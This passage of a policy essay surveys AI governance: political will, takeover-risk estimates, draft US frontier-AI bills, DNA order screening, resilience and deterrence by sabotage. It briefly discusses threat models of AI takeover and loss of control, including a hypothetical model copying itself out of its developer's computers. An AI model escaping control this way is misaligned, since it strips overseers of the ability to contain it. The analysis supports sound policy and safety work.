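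The gap of 26 percentage points is between the 69% of people who said they would pay and the 43% that respondents guessed would. Saying yes did not commit anyone to paying, and if many of the 69% would not really pay, the guess might be closer to the truth. A related experiment by the same team, *Misperceived Social Norms and Willingness to Act Against Climate Change*, is more persuasive because it involved real money. Telling American adults how many others were trying to fight global warming increased their donations to a climate charity, especially among those sceptical about the threat.

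The AI polls above record people's own opinions, not their guesses about what others think, so they cannot show whether a similar gap exists for AI. A direct test would ask Americans whether they would accept slower economic growth in return for safer AI, and then how many of their neighbours they think would. Asking officials in Washington and Beijing such questions about each other would be even more useful, though neither group would have much reason to answer honestly.

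### What cynicism does

Expectations can change behaviour even when the payoffs stay the same. In *The Name of the Game*, Liberman, Samuels and Ross (2004) had students play a prisoner's dilemma. About two-thirds cooperated when the experimenters called it the "Community Game", but only about a third did when they called it the "Wall Street Game". In *Social Framing Effects*, Ellingsen and colleagues (2012) found that the effect of such labels disappeared when the second player could see the first player's move. The label seems to have changed what players expected of each other more than what they wanted. If so, verification has the further benefit of making cynical assumptions matter less, because each side can see what the other has done.

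Cynicism about politicians does not always stop people from voting. *Cynical and Engaged* (De Vreese and Semetko, 2002) studied Denmark's referendum on the euro and found that news coverage of campaign tactics made people more cynical but no less likely to vote. The American votes on data centres fit this finding, since people who trust neither party can still turn out to block construction.

Fatalism about AI may also matter less than one would expect. A professional policy advocate, commenting on *The current bottleneck is political will, not research* (Segerie, 2026), describes a trial in which the research group Social Change Lab presented eleven possible harms from AI to about 3,500 people. Anger predicted willingness to act, but fear and fatalism did not. Extinction moved people least, and reading about AI-enabled warfare made them more worried about extinction than reading about extinction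 itself did. The trial measured stated willingness, so it may be a poor guide to who would still be campaigning a year later.

None of these studies tested governments. In the trust dilemma between two states, a government races if it thinks the chance that its rival will hold back is below 50%, so unwarranted cynicism can start a race that neither side wants. But if the rival does plan to cheat, cynicism protects the government. Misplaced distrust and misplaced trust both occurred with germ weapons, when Soviet scientists wrongly distrusted Nixon and Western governments trusted Moscow too much.

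### Segerie's case for persuasion

Charbel-Raphaël Segerie believes the main obstacle is ignorance among policymakers. He runs CeSIA, a French think tank that lobbies officials about AI risk, and he tells readers to discount his argument accordingly. He thinks researchers already know of many fairly cheap precautions that companies and governments do not take. He estimates that most of the world's 100 to 1,000 most influential policymakers have never had a serious conversation about catastrophic risk from AI.

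Segerie divides policymakers into four levels:

- Level 0: they know that serious people see a big problem.
- Level 1: they are convinced that AI poses an existential risk.
- Level 2: they actively push for measures against it.
- Level 3: they keep pushing even when they are isolated or it costs them something.

Only Level 3 clearly amounts to political will. Segerie counts roughly three members of the US Congress at that level: Senators Josh Hawley, Richard Blumenthal and Bernie Sanders. Hawley and Blumenthal proposed mandatory tests of frontier models, with penalties, while Hawley's party held the White House and was working against such rules. Segerie says his typical meeting with a senior policymaker starts below Level 0.

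He also counts 40 current members of Congress, about 7%, who have publicly discussed loss of control or artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. He says the number has risen from a handful in early 2023 and doubles roughly every 5.5 months. But growth from four members to 40 in about 40 months would mean a doubling every 12 months, so the faster rate can describe only part of the period. From July 2026, half of Congress would have discussed these subjects by about October 2027 at the faster rate but by about spring 2029 at the slower one, a difference that matters to anyone who expects dangerous AI soon. Members who discuss these subjects may still vote against legislation on them.

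His other count covers the 1,534 written submissions to the UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance. Segerie's team searched for exact words and found "cyber" in 518 submissions, "superintelligence" in 15 and "takeover" in one. This method misses submissions that describe the danger in other words. A commenter had an AI model read every submission and found 108, or 7%, that raised loss of control or something similar, including those from the African Union and South Korea's AI safety institute. Segerie replied that only about nine or ten mentioned extinction or human disempowerment, and he added the 7% figure to the essay. More than 200 submissions called for "red lines", limits that no AI developer may cross, so many organisations evidently want firm rules without sharing Segerie's main reason for them.

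Some may share the worry but keep quiet. About ten civil society organisations, most of which had signed a public call for red lines, wrote a joint submission to an international consultation that named no specific risk. They feared that officials who disagreed about a risk would stop reading. CeSIA spent two weeks considering whether to sign, then declined and sent its own text. Segerie admits that CeSIA had also removed a page on AI risks from its website to look more institutional. Each decision may be sensible, but together they could lead officials to conclude that hardly anyone is worried, creating a perception gap like the one on climate.

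Even if Segerie is right about what officials believe, persuasion may not be the best use of more money. He cites research by Broockman and Kalla in which ten-minute doorstep conversations with voters, among the best persuasion methods known, shifted attitudes by only about 0.08 standard deviations. He concludes that advocates must repeat themselves and coordinate, but a sceptic could equally conclude that persuasion has little effect. Segerie says American AI governance employs about 3.6 researchers for every advocate. He would prefer equal numbers, or even three advocates per researcher, but he offers this as a rough judgement.

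His most encouraging example comes from Canada, where one employee of the campaign group ControlAI persuaded members of parliament from several parties to sign a statement on superintelligence. A series of parliamentary hearings followed. This was fast progress for one person, but neither the statement nor the hearings restrict what companies may build.

Officials' incentives may be a bigger obstacle than their beliefs. Of 97 meetings that senior European Commission officials held on AI in 2023, 84 were with industry and 12 with civil society, according to figures Segerie cites from the campaign group Corporate Europe Observatory. One commenter, a former corporate lobbyist, argued that American politicians mainly seek money and votes, and that advocates will be outspent. On this view, a senator may understand the danger and still do nothing, because only 1% of voters would notice. Segerie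 accepts that public pressure also matters, but thinks direct conversations can reach decision-makers much faster.

Segerie also argues against waiting for a frightening incident to persuade people, because officials recognise a warning only if they already know what it would mean. When Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, ministers' advisers took cybersecurity more seriously but did not go on to consider loss of control, and some asked him whether it was just hype. He wrote this in July 2026, before most of that summer's incidents became public. OpenAI's later pauses suggest that companies can respond to a warning, but the steady polls support his view as far as the public is concerned.

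### Premature rules and misdirected alarm

Dean Ball, a former White House adviser on AI, worries that governments will act too early. Segerie says Ball takes superintelligence fairly seriously but thinks a rush to legislate would lock in bad rules, especially since he considers the US government incompetent and self-serving. Segerie replies that waiting makes sense to Ball only because he thinks catastrophe is unlikely. If the chance of an AI takeover is about one in two, Segerie argues, doing nothing is far more dangerous than passing a flawed law.

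This reply is incomplete because the case for a law depends on how much the law reduces the risk. A law that leaves a 50% risk unchanged achieves nothing, and one that drives development into secret military projects could increase the risk. Segerie gives a better answer in the discussion below his essay, where he defends incident reports and outside tests partly because they would show whether stricter rules are needed. Ball could accept these measures more easily than a permanent licensing system, because they would produce the evidence he wants legislators to have before going further.

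Ball also disputes that officials are ignorant. After the New Delhi summit, he said that people in global policy circles consider talk of very powerful AI impolite because they see "AGI" as an American imperialist idea. If they have heard the argument and rejected it, repeating it may only irritate them. Segerie answers that Ball himself changed some minds in Delhi with the help of a report, and that officials who distrust American companies might listen to advocates with no ties to those companies.

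Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, makes an objection close to Landau-Taylor's. According to Segerie's summary of *On Pessimization*, Ngo argues that raising awareness backfires when advocates have no concrete proposals, because the people they alarm put their energy into racing or into founding new laboratories such as OpenAI. Segerie partly agrees, but says that advocates now have specific requests, such as firm enforcement of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI.

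That answers the charge of vagueness, which applied to the Elders' letter, but it does less to address the worry about how listeners will respond. An official who learns that AI could decide a war may ignore the request for safety tests and ask for a bigger military budget. Segerie also weakens his reply by urging advocates to unite behind one demand and saying that which demand they choose might matter less than their unity. If Ngo is right, the content of the demand matters a great deal.

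### Putting a number on political will

Ryan Greenblatt, of the AI safety group Redwood Research, has tried to estimate how far political will could lower the risk of an AI takeover. He compares several scenarios. In Plan D, which roughly matches the present, perhaps ten people inside each company are trying to implement safety measures. In Plan A, governments slow AI development under a strong international agreement with real enforcement. Greenblatt first put the chance of a takeover at about 45% under Plan D and 7% under Plan A.

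Greenblatt has since become less optimistic. Segerie gives the newer figure for Plan A as about 19%, a reduction of 58%, and notes that a reduction of 84% would now require a nearly ideal version of the plan. Greenblatt commented under the essay that the benefit depends heavily on how well governments carry out the plan and how lasting and focused their political will is. He also said he now defines the plans somewhat differently, so the old and new estimates are not strictly comparable.

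If advocates made Plan A one percentage point more likely and Plan D one point less likely, the overall risk would fall by 0.38 percentage points on the first estimates and by 0.26 on the later ones. Either reduction would be very large for a risk of this kind.

But these are one expert's judgements. There are no observed outcomes under Plan A and Plan D to compare, as a doctor can compare patients who had an operation with patients who did not. Greenblatt's estimate of the remaining risk under Plan A rose from 7% to 19% because he changed his mind and his definitions.

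The comparison may also overstate the effect of political will. Governments would be more likely to agree to Plan A if AI had already shown clear signs of danger or if leaders were unusually competent, and either condition would affect the risk even without an agreement. An agreement in the present world would therefore not necessarily change the risk by the difference between 45% and 19%.

### Will there be a binding agreement?

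Greenblatt's figures assume an agreement that may never happen. "AI 2040", which Greenblatt co-wrote, presents its version of Plan A as a proposal, not a prediction, as Rodriguez and Cox note in their introduction to an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the group behind the plan. According to Lawfare, Kokotajlo has already changed his estimate of how likely policymakers are to adopt it. That is a reason not to rely heavily on any single forecast of what governments will do.

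Far more European specialists in one survey wanted strong global rules for AI than expected them. *Governing rapid technological change* (Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues, 2025) reports a Policy Delphi, a survey in several rounds designed to bring out disagreements among experts. Of the 203 people invited in 2024, 29 took part in at least one of the two rounds, mostly academics, policymakers and think tank staff. In the first round, 86% said that strong global instruments for governing AI by 2030, such as treaties or international bodies, would be desirable. Only 28% thought them likely, 37% thought them unlikely, and the rest chose the middle of the scale.

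Only 22 panelists answered the question about likelihood, so the 28% represents six people. If two people had answered differently, the figure would have moved by nine points. Few panelists came from industry, and people who agree to fill in two questionnaires on AI governance probably care about it more than most. They answered before the Paris summit and before the UN set up its scientific panel, so their answers are more useful as a record of expectations in 2024 than as a current forecast.

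They had low expectations of the UN in particular. They rated technical standards bodies, and agreements through organisations such as the Council of Europe and the OECD, as potentially the most important forums for global cooperation on AI. Cooperation through the UN scored considerably lower, apparently because they doubted it could keep up with the technology. The UN's dialogue on AI has started slowly, so they have had little reason to change their minds so far.

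The experts were also pessimistic about governments in general, with 81% expecting AI to develop too fast for governments to keep up over the next ten years. But when asked what would keep the EU's own rules effective, they put the most weight on giving regulators enough resources to enforce them. Ojanen and colleagues also found that 80% opposed continued reliance on industry self-regulation. One respondent cited Britain, where companies had promised early access to their models for testing but had not provided it.

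Any forecast of "a binding AI treaty" also depends on what counts as one. The Council of Europe's convention on AI needs only five ratifications to take effect, at least three of them from the council's own members, so it could become binding without the United States or China. A forecast of a binding treaty would then be correct even though neither of the two leading AI powers had accepted a limit on its most advanced models.

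## Proposals that one government can adopt

A government can prepare for disasters, regulate companies on its own territory and pay for better defences without a rival's consent. It also has courts and inspectors to enforce its rules. It may still lack the political will, because such measures impose costs now and their benefits may come long after the next election.

### The American law on catastrophic risk

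In June 2022 U.S. senators Rob Portman, a Republican, and Gary Peters, a Democrat, introduced a bill on global catastrophic risk. According to *Senate Report 117-254*, the bill would have created a committee drawn from across the government to list the risks that could set back or destroy human civilisation, estimate how likely each was, and report on whether the government could keep working if they occurred.

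Kaushik (2022), in *A Step Forward in Mitigating Existential Threats*, made the economic case for the Portman–Peters bill. COVID-19 had cost the United States over $16 trillion, while the White House wanted $65 billion to help prevent the next pandemic. On those figures, the spending would pay for itself if it lowered the chance of another such pandemic by about 0.4 percentage points. But the bill offered a study, not prevention itself. Kaushik expected some people to call it unnecessary bureaucracy and answered that the stakes were too high to take chances, but the same argument could justify almost any committee. A better reply is that officials had little reason to compare rarer and larger dangers, because most emergency law deals with familiar events such as hurricanes and floods.

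Congress added the bill to the annual defence act that December, as Congress Docket's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022* records, so it never needed a separate House vote. The final law requires the secretary of homeland security and the head of the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA), which leads disaster relief, to assess the risks within a year and then every ten years. They must also write a strategy for protecting civilians in a catastrophe and test it in an exercise. Committees of Congress receive the assessment, but officials face no penalty if it is late or poor.

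The research organisation RAND did the first assessment for the two agencies. RAND (2024) examined AI, asteroids and comets, nuclear war, severe pandemics, supervolcanoes and rapid climate change, and judged that the overall risk would probably rise over the next decade. According to *Global Existential Risks* (Pielke, 2024), the government published the assessment around the start of November 2024, about ten months after the deadline. The next one is due at the end of 2033. A ten-year interval suits volcanoes, but the official assessment already predates all the AI incidents of 2026.

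Less than three months after the assessment came out, President Trump called for FEMA to be dissolved in its current form, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The FEMA Act of 2025* (2026). Congress has since considered bills to reform the agency. The catastrophic-risk law was still in the federal code in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *Global Catastrophic Risk Management*. Agencies that face abolition are unlikely to prioritize a plan for supervolcanoes, though. Congress legislated on most of these dangers before they did great harm, which counts against the forecast that governments act only after a disaster. But it asked for very little, and no company or foreign rival stood to lose anything.

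### Wales's commissioner for future generations

Wales's Well-being of Future Generations Act of 2015 requires ministers, local councils and health boards to set long-term objectives and take all reasonable steps to meet them. It also created a permanent, independent commissioner to represent future generations, who can review these bodies' progress and make recommendations. A body must follow a recommendation or publish its reasons for doing something else. The commissioner cannot fine anyone or overrule a decision, so a body that fails to comply risks only public embarrassment.

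The best-known evidence that the act has had an effect is the Welsh government's decision not to build a motorway relief road around Newport, which would have cost about £1.4 billion. Sophie Howe, the first commissioner, argued that the road failed the act's long-term test and that the money should go to public transport. A planning inspector recommended building it, but the first minister, Mark Drakeford, rejected it in June 2019. He cited both the cost and the damage to the environment, so nobody can tell how much Howe's opposition contributed.

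When opponents of a school closure tried to use the act in court, the judge refused to hear the case and described the duty as deliberately vague and aspirational. The national auditor, Audit Wales (2025), concluded in *No Time to Lose* that the act had not brought about the intended system-wide change.

Critics of the Welsh model therefore mostly complain that the commissioner has too little power. Israel gave a similar official more power when its parliament created a Commission for Future Generations in 2001. The commissioner could demand time to examine a bill before members voted on it. Members came to resent the delays and did not appoint a successor when the first term ended in 2006. Hungary set up a separate ombudsman for future generations in 2008 and reduced the post to a deputy ombudsman in 2012. Wales has kept its office, and Derek Walker took over from Howe in 2023 for a seven-year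 term.

Three countries are too few to establish a rule, but the pattern makes sense. Future people have no votes, so an office that speaks for them depends on the tolerance of the politicians it obstructs. The Welsh commissioner's defenders reply that published reasons change how officials prepare decisions, even when nobody enforces them. That may be true of decisions about roads and schools, but nobody has tested it on a decision about a dangerous technology, where a government would give up a military or commercial advantage.

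### Four drafts of an American AI law

Dario Amodei's company, Anthropic, had previously asked mainly for transparency, but he now wants binding rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he takes the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) as a model because aircraft, like AI, are valuable and can kill many people if companies build them badly. The rules would cover models trained with more than a set amount of computing. Outside evaluators would test those models for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated AI research that could make the other three worse. The government could block or reverse a release if it found the risk unacceptable.

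Amodei accepts that regulators often know too little to make good rules. He says this was a strong reason to hold back in 2023 and 2024, when nobody knew what form the risks would take, but is a weaker one now that some risks have appeared. He also warns that AI may later resemble weapons-grade nuclear material more than aircraft and need stricter control.

California, New York and Illinois passed laws on safety frameworks, transparency and incident reports before Congress acted, as AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes. A single federal law would spare companies from following several sets of rules, so the main dispute in Washington became whether such a law should override the state laws.

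In June 2026, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a 269-page draft that would have suspended state laws on AI development for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Obernolte had spent months looking for a Democratic partner. LawAI reports that Trahan agreed to join him after Anthropic's Mythos model showed what AI could do in cyberattacks, so a warning was enough to get at least one legislator to act. The House Democrats' commission on AI opposed the draft within hours, according to DLA Piper's *US Federal*.

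Seven weeks later the two introduced the part about advanced models as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act. By December, Trahan had revised it without Obernolte's formal support, and two stronger proposals had appeared. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares the three. The fourth column of the table describes the draft that Anthropic circulated in Congress and *Politico* published in October.

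| | FRONTIER Act, revised | MONITOR Act | SAFE AI Act, draft | Anthropic's draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors in Congress | Trahan (Democrat) | Adam Schiff (Democrat) | Two Democrats, one Republican | None |
| Approval before release | No licence, but the government can block a dangerous model | Advanced models need approval | Models must meet government standards; the commerce secretary can block them | No licence; the government must ask a court to block a model |
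| Evaluators | Independent organisations | Independent organisations | Government staff inside the companies | Private evaluators who certify themselves |
| Stronger state laws | Remain in force | Remain in force | Remain in force | Lapse if they govern frontier AI |
| Position in early December | Summary released 19 November | Announced 3 December | Draft text released 2 December | Anthropic is revising parts of it |

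The proposals differ most in how much they depend on trust in the evaluators. *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (Bot Mutiny, 2026) describes a draft by Anthropic that lets companies choose and pay their own evaluators, as long as the fee does not depend on the result. Evaluators who find an imminent danger must report it to the Commerce Department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment. But a company can hire an evaluator who is less likely to find a danger. Charlie Bullock of LawAI predicts that auditors would compete to offer the cheapest and least bothersome audits (quoted in Hashim, 2026, *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*). The original FRONTIER Act would have licensed evaluators to prevent this. In his essay, Amodei also called for evaluators whom the government authorises and inspects, so his company's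 draft fell short of his own proposal.

The SAFE AI Act avoids the problem by having government staff test a model before a company releases it and before the company uses it internally. Testing before internal use matters because several of the incidents in 2026 involved unreleased models. But government testers need enough expertise to keep up with people who earn far more than civil servants. The June draft set aside $100 million a year for the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's testing body, according to Your AI Reference's *Congress unveils 269-page Great American AI Act* (2026).

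Stopping a model would be hardest under Anthropic's draft. The Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court that the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of over $1 billion in damage, or of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. The court would owe no deference to the department or the evaluators. It would have to weigh the harm that blocking the model would do to the company, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objects that the draft does not tell the court to weigh the harm of allowing the model.

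Anthropic understandably wants a judge involved, because a president who could block any model might use the power to punish a company he disliked. Hashim describes Anthropic as the target of a capricious executive branch, and Amodei's essay asks for protection against political favouritism. But courts can provide that protection after a model has been blocked. The FAA, Amodei's own template, can ground a type of aircraft immediately and defend the decision later. If a model may already be copying itself or helping someone build a weapon, waiting for a judge could make the power to block it useless.

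The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal on liability. It would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. If an AI agent broke into a company's systems, for example, the company could seek compensation from the agent's developer. Liability doesn't require anyone to forecast the harm, but it is a poor deterrent to catastrophic harm, because a developer goes bankrupt whether the damage is ten times its assets or a thousand times. Harm on that scale has to be addressed by a rule that applies before release.

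A related weakness is that the same fine burdens a larger company less. The June draft covered developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue and allowed penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day. A single violation lasting a year could therefore cost $365 million, which is 73% of revenue for the smallest company covered but less than 1% for a company with revenue of $50 billion. The proposed SAFE AI Act would also include civil penalties and emergency power to stop a dangerous model, according to Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026). For the largest companies, the power to stop a release is probably a stronger threat than fines.

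The SAFE AI Act would also let the testing centre limit how fast a company's models gain abilities, and require people to keep meaningful oversight of AI research. Hashim and colleagues read this as a power to ban fully automated AI research. They see timing as the bill's biggest problem. The commerce secretary could issue emergency orders almost at once, but most other measures would start after 18 months. If Congress passed the bill in January 2027, those measures would begin in July 2028. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, has said that AI might be fully improving itself in 2027.

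Some opponents of these bills want one national standard and dislike letting the states add their own rules. Trump has said he is reluctant to add guardrails, and any bill would need either his signature or a congressional override. Some lawyers also expect legislators to write bad rules. Frazier (2026), in *How to Handle “The Adolescence of Technology” Like Adults*, criticises state proposals that would make AI companion services remind users, sometimes every hour, that they are talking to an AI. Nobody knows whether the reminders help, and users may learn to ignore them. Frazier also reports that startups doubt that revenue thresholds spare them the regulatory burden. He recommends sunset clauses, which make a law expire unless legislators renew it, and a duty to collect data on whether the law works.

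Sunset clauses remove rules that turn out to be too strict or pointless, but they do not strengthen rules that are too weak, and a law with a fixed list of requirements can have both faults. Nat Purser of the auditing group AVERI makes this complaint about Anthropic's draft, which would override state laws without letting the Commerce Department set its own standards. Only Congress could then strengthen the rules. Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, has said that the wording on state laws was "not precise enough" and that the company would revise it.

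Safety groups including Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026), Consumer Reports and Common Cause set out their minimum demands in a letter to Senate leaders on 16 September. They asked for binding government standards, mandatory independent audits, and freedom for states to go further. The revised FRONTIER Act does not meet the first demand because it contains no binding federal safety standards.

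No bill was close to passing. Saxena (2026), in *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*, reported that committees had approved eleven AI bills by mid-September but none had reached the House floor. Senate proposals ranged from John Kennedy's "kill switch" to Bernie Sanders's ban on superintelligence, and Stanciuc (2026), in *Sen.John Kennedy will introduce an AI kill switch bill on Wednesday*, found no timetable for a vote on any of them. Bills that have not passed lapse when the current Congress ends in early January 2027, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them in a Congress that the Democrats control.

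The White House has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors. A White House order can be issued quickly, but the next president can cancel it just as fast. Hashim and colleagues think the MONITOR Act would in effect write the administration's current approach into law. Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar (2026), in *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI*, suggest concentrating on promising approaches that need no federal involvement. They also recommend disclosure programmes and legal protection for researchers who look for flaws. Much will depend on how the states use their existing laws, and Ziosi (2026), in *Trust but Verify*, expects California's choices to influence rules well beyond the state.

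### Screening orders for synthetic DNA

A laboratory can order DNA over the internet by sending a company the sequence it wants. This is routine in medical research, but researchers have also rebuilt viruses from such orders, including polio in 2002 and horsepox, a relative of smallpox, in 2017. A company that screens orders compares each one with known dangerous sequences and checks who the customer is. If an order looks suspicious, an expert reviews it before the company ships it.

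Hardly anyone objects to this in principle. Free screening software exists, and many of the larger companies have screened voluntarily since they formed a consortium in 2009. But a company that screens carefully must pay reviewers and sometimes delay or lose orders, which gives careless competitors an advantage. Parts of the industry would therefore welcome a law that binds every seller.

Voluntary screening has left large gaps. Rey Edison, Shay Toner and Kevin Esvelt of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology tested it, with the FBI's approval, by ordering pieces of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 companies. In 2024 they reported that 36 had supplied the pieces. The buyer was a genuine biosecurity organisation, and few people have the skill to turn such pieces into a working virus, so the test measured how well companies screen orders rather than how likely an attack is.

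AI is making dangerous sequences harder to screen for. Bruce Wittmann and colleagues at Microsoft reported in *Science* in 2025 that AI tools could redesign known toxins so that screening software often missed them. After its developers updated the software, it caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. A law that fixed one list of forbidden sequences would soon be out of date, so legislators need to give an agency the power to keep revising the standard.

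In the United States, presidents have tried to achieve most of what a screening law would do without passing one. President Biden's 2023 order on AI led to a rule that researchers with federal grants should buy DNA only from companies that screen. Researchers who broke the rule could lose federal money, much as with the gene-splicing rules after Asilomar, but the rule did not cover private buyers. In May 2025, President Trump ordered officials to revise or replace it within 90 days. They missed the deadline, although his AI plan that July again called for screening. The change of president interrupted the measure even though both presidents favoured it.

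Senators Tom Cotton, a Republican, and Amy Klobuchar, a Democrat, introduced a bill in early 2026 that would require sellers to screen orders from all customers. The Commerce Department would write the rules, check compliance and fine violators. Orders for dangerous sequences, or from customers the seller cannot identify, would get a closer look. The European Commission proposed similar duties in December 2025 as part of a biotechnology law. As of December 2026, the United States still did not require screening of all orders.

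Opposition probably does not explain the delay, since few people oppose screening. Some scientists worry about slower deliveries and about showing confidential designs to a reviewer, and some sellers fear that customers will order from abroad. Legislators also have to settle technical questions, such as what to do about desktop machines that let laboratories print their own DNA. These problems look solvable. But no large group of voters demands screening, no attack with mail-order DNA has made the news, and members of Congress have little to gain from spending scarce time on it. Screening can therefore wait years for someone to make it a priority, even though it is cheap and popular with those who have heard of it.

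Screening would also stop only some attackers. A state programme like Biopreparat, or a skilled group with the right equipment, could make its own DNA. Supporters reply that less skilled attackers are far more numerous, and that forcing them to find another route slows them down and makes them more likely to be discovered. This is a good argument as long as nobody treats screening as sufficient.

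### Resilience

All these rules are meant to prevent a disaster. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), Sayash Kapoor, Rishi Bommasani and Arvind Narayanan call societal resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. They expect AI's abilities to keep improving quickly but its effects to spread more slowly, at the pace at which people and organisations change. That would leave time to reform institutions and strengthen them against shocks.

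In an earlier essay, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor contrasted resilience with attempts to limit who has access to powerful AI. Such attempts fail completely once a model leaks, whereas a hospital that can work without its computers can cope with a cyberattack no matter who carries it out. Narayanan and Kapoor also worried that restricting AI to a few companies would concentrate power.

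Grain reserves, rationing plans and crops that tolerate cold could save people even if diplomacy failed to prevent a nuclear war. Lili Xia and colleagues estimated in *Nature Food* in 2022 that a nuclear war between the United States and Russia could starve more than five billion people, because soot would block sunlight and ruin harvests around the world. Most of those people would die long after the explosions, and many would be in countries that took no part in the war.

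A government can start all this alone through its budget. The triggers are known hazards and the results of exercises, and auditors can check whether the stocks exist. In most countries, though, ministers face no penalty for letting the stocks run down. Opposition usually takes the form of neglect, because a grain warehouse that nobody has needed for 20 years is easy to cut. The American law of 2022 covers some of the planning, but it does not provide the stocks or ensure that FEMA will be able to use them.

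The main objection is that resilience helps only if people survive to recover, so it cannot help after the kind of catastrophe that Ord fears. An AI that deliberately worked against human recovery would also be harder to recover from than any storm. Kapoor and his co-authors can answer that such an AI would still have to break into banks, power grids and laboratories, and that each failed attempt would give people more time to notice. They would add that these defences are useful even if superintelligence never arrives. The reply is persuasive for systems that people can harden in advance, but it depends on their view that AI's effects will spread slowly. Someone who expects superintelligence within two or three years will find it much less reassuring.

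### Defensive technology

Other writers want inventors to favour defence over attack. In *My techno-optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed speeding up technologies that protect people without giving anyone power over them. His examples include better air filters, faster vaccines and software that developers can prove free of certain flaws. Bostrom had argued for a similar approach two decades earlier, which he called "differential technological development".

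One candidate is far-ultraviolet light, which kills airborne microbes and appears to be much safer for skin and eyes than ordinary germicidal lamps. Ewan Eadie and colleagues (2022) tested it in a room-sized chamber while continuously spraying bacteria into it. Five lamps reduced the number of live bacteria in the air by about 98%. A hospital or school with such lamps would have some protection against a virus that nobody had identified yet. The experiment used one kind of bacterium in an empty chamber, so it does not show how many infections the lamps would prevent among people who talk and eat together.

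Companies will buy less defensive technology than society needs because they receive only part of the benefit. An office that cleans its air, for example, also protects its workers' families. Governments can correct this by paying for research, placing large orders or setting air standards for public buildings, which inspectors could check as they check fire doors. They can also remove delays. Amodei notes that a new drug typically spends seven or eight years in the approval process, and thinks faster approval could help with biodefence. As of December 2026, government efforts consisted of a loose set of research projects and purchases, with no law coordinating them.

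Critics reply that defence and attack often use the same knowledge. An AI that finds software flaws for engineers to repair can also find them for a thief, and research on vaccines can teach someone how a virus evades immunity. Advocates answer that this is a reason to choose defences carefully. Air filters and lamps, for example, don't help anyone build a weapon. With software, a government can give the owners of power grids and banks early access to a powerful model so they can repair flaws before attackers get similar tools. This works only if the owners make the repairs and criminals are some way behind. Defence is also unlikely to work against every technology, and nobody has found a cheap protection against a nuclear warhead.

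### Deterrence by threatened sabotage

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then the head of the data company Scale AI, argue that no great power would let another build AI that could dominate it. A rival would steal information about the project, then use cyberattacks to spoil the model's training, and if necessary attack the data centre or its power supply. Because every state would expect such sabotage, none should try to build such AI. They call this "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and combine it with domestic investment and export controls on chips.

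In the earlier example with two states, a state gets 5 from racing alone, 3 from joint restraint and 1 from a joint race. If sabotage succeeds with probability s and pulls the racing state back to 1, racing alone brings 5 − 4s on average, which is worse than joint restraint if s is above 50%. The threat of sabotage must also be believable. The state that falls behind gets 0 if it does nothing and s on average if it tries sabotage. With s at 60%, it will act only if it expects to lose less than 0.6 from retaliation, and it might well expect to lose more against a nuclear power.

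The trigger is the weakest part of the plan. A government can see a missile launch, but it may see nothing when a very capable model becomes a dominant one. Jason Ross Arnold (2025) points out in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* that spies may miss a decisive advance in algorithms or mistake an ordinary one for it. A missed advance leaves the threat useless, and a false alarm could start a war. In nuclear deterrence, a state that holds its fire keeps the ability to strike back. If superintelligence would be decisive, a state that waits may lose that ability, so it has a reason to attack early.

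Hendrycks and Adam Khoja replied in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025) that a threat can work without a perfectly clear line, as it did in the Cold War, and that governments can make the line clearer by talking about it. They suggest watching for projects that hand AI research over to AI at great speed. They also argue that the alternatives are worse, because rivals who fear domination will consider sabotage whether or not anyone writes a doctrine. *Superintelligence Strategy* recommends building data centres far from cities, so that an attack on one would kill few people and be less likely to start a wider war.

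They are probably right that states are tempted to sabotage a rival's projects, but that temptation alone doesn't make a stable policy, and the plan lacks the parts that would. Washington and Beijing have not agreed on which projects would be forbidden, and their planned warning channel has no published terms for telling an accident from an attack. A state that wanted to avoid sabotage would also need to convince its rival that its own data centres were doing nothing forbidden, either by letting the rival inspect them or by accepting inspectors whom both sides trust.

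## Proposals for treaties and international bodies

National laws apply only within a country's borders, and a treaty binds only the governments that accept it. The more an international proposal would require of governments, the fewer are likely to agree. Proposals range from exchanging emergency plans, which a few companies could begin on their own, to rewriting the Charter of the United Nations.

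### Exchanging emergency plans

AI companies' safety policies deal mostly with prevention. Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, argues that they neglect what happens when prevention fails. Suppose a model copies itself out of its developer's computers but cannot improve itself. Cloud providers, power companies and governments might all have to respond, but they have not agreed whether this counts as an emergency or who should warn whom. Governments have settled similar questions in other fields. They share a scale for rating nuclear incidents, and international health rules set a time limit for reporting certain outbreaks.

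Mengesha proposes a "Scenario Response Registry". A public authority would publish a set of scenarios, and each participant would file a plan stating what would make it act, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The authority would compare the plans and might find, for example, that a developer expects a cloud provider to cut off a rogue model within an hour, while the provider's own plan allows a day.

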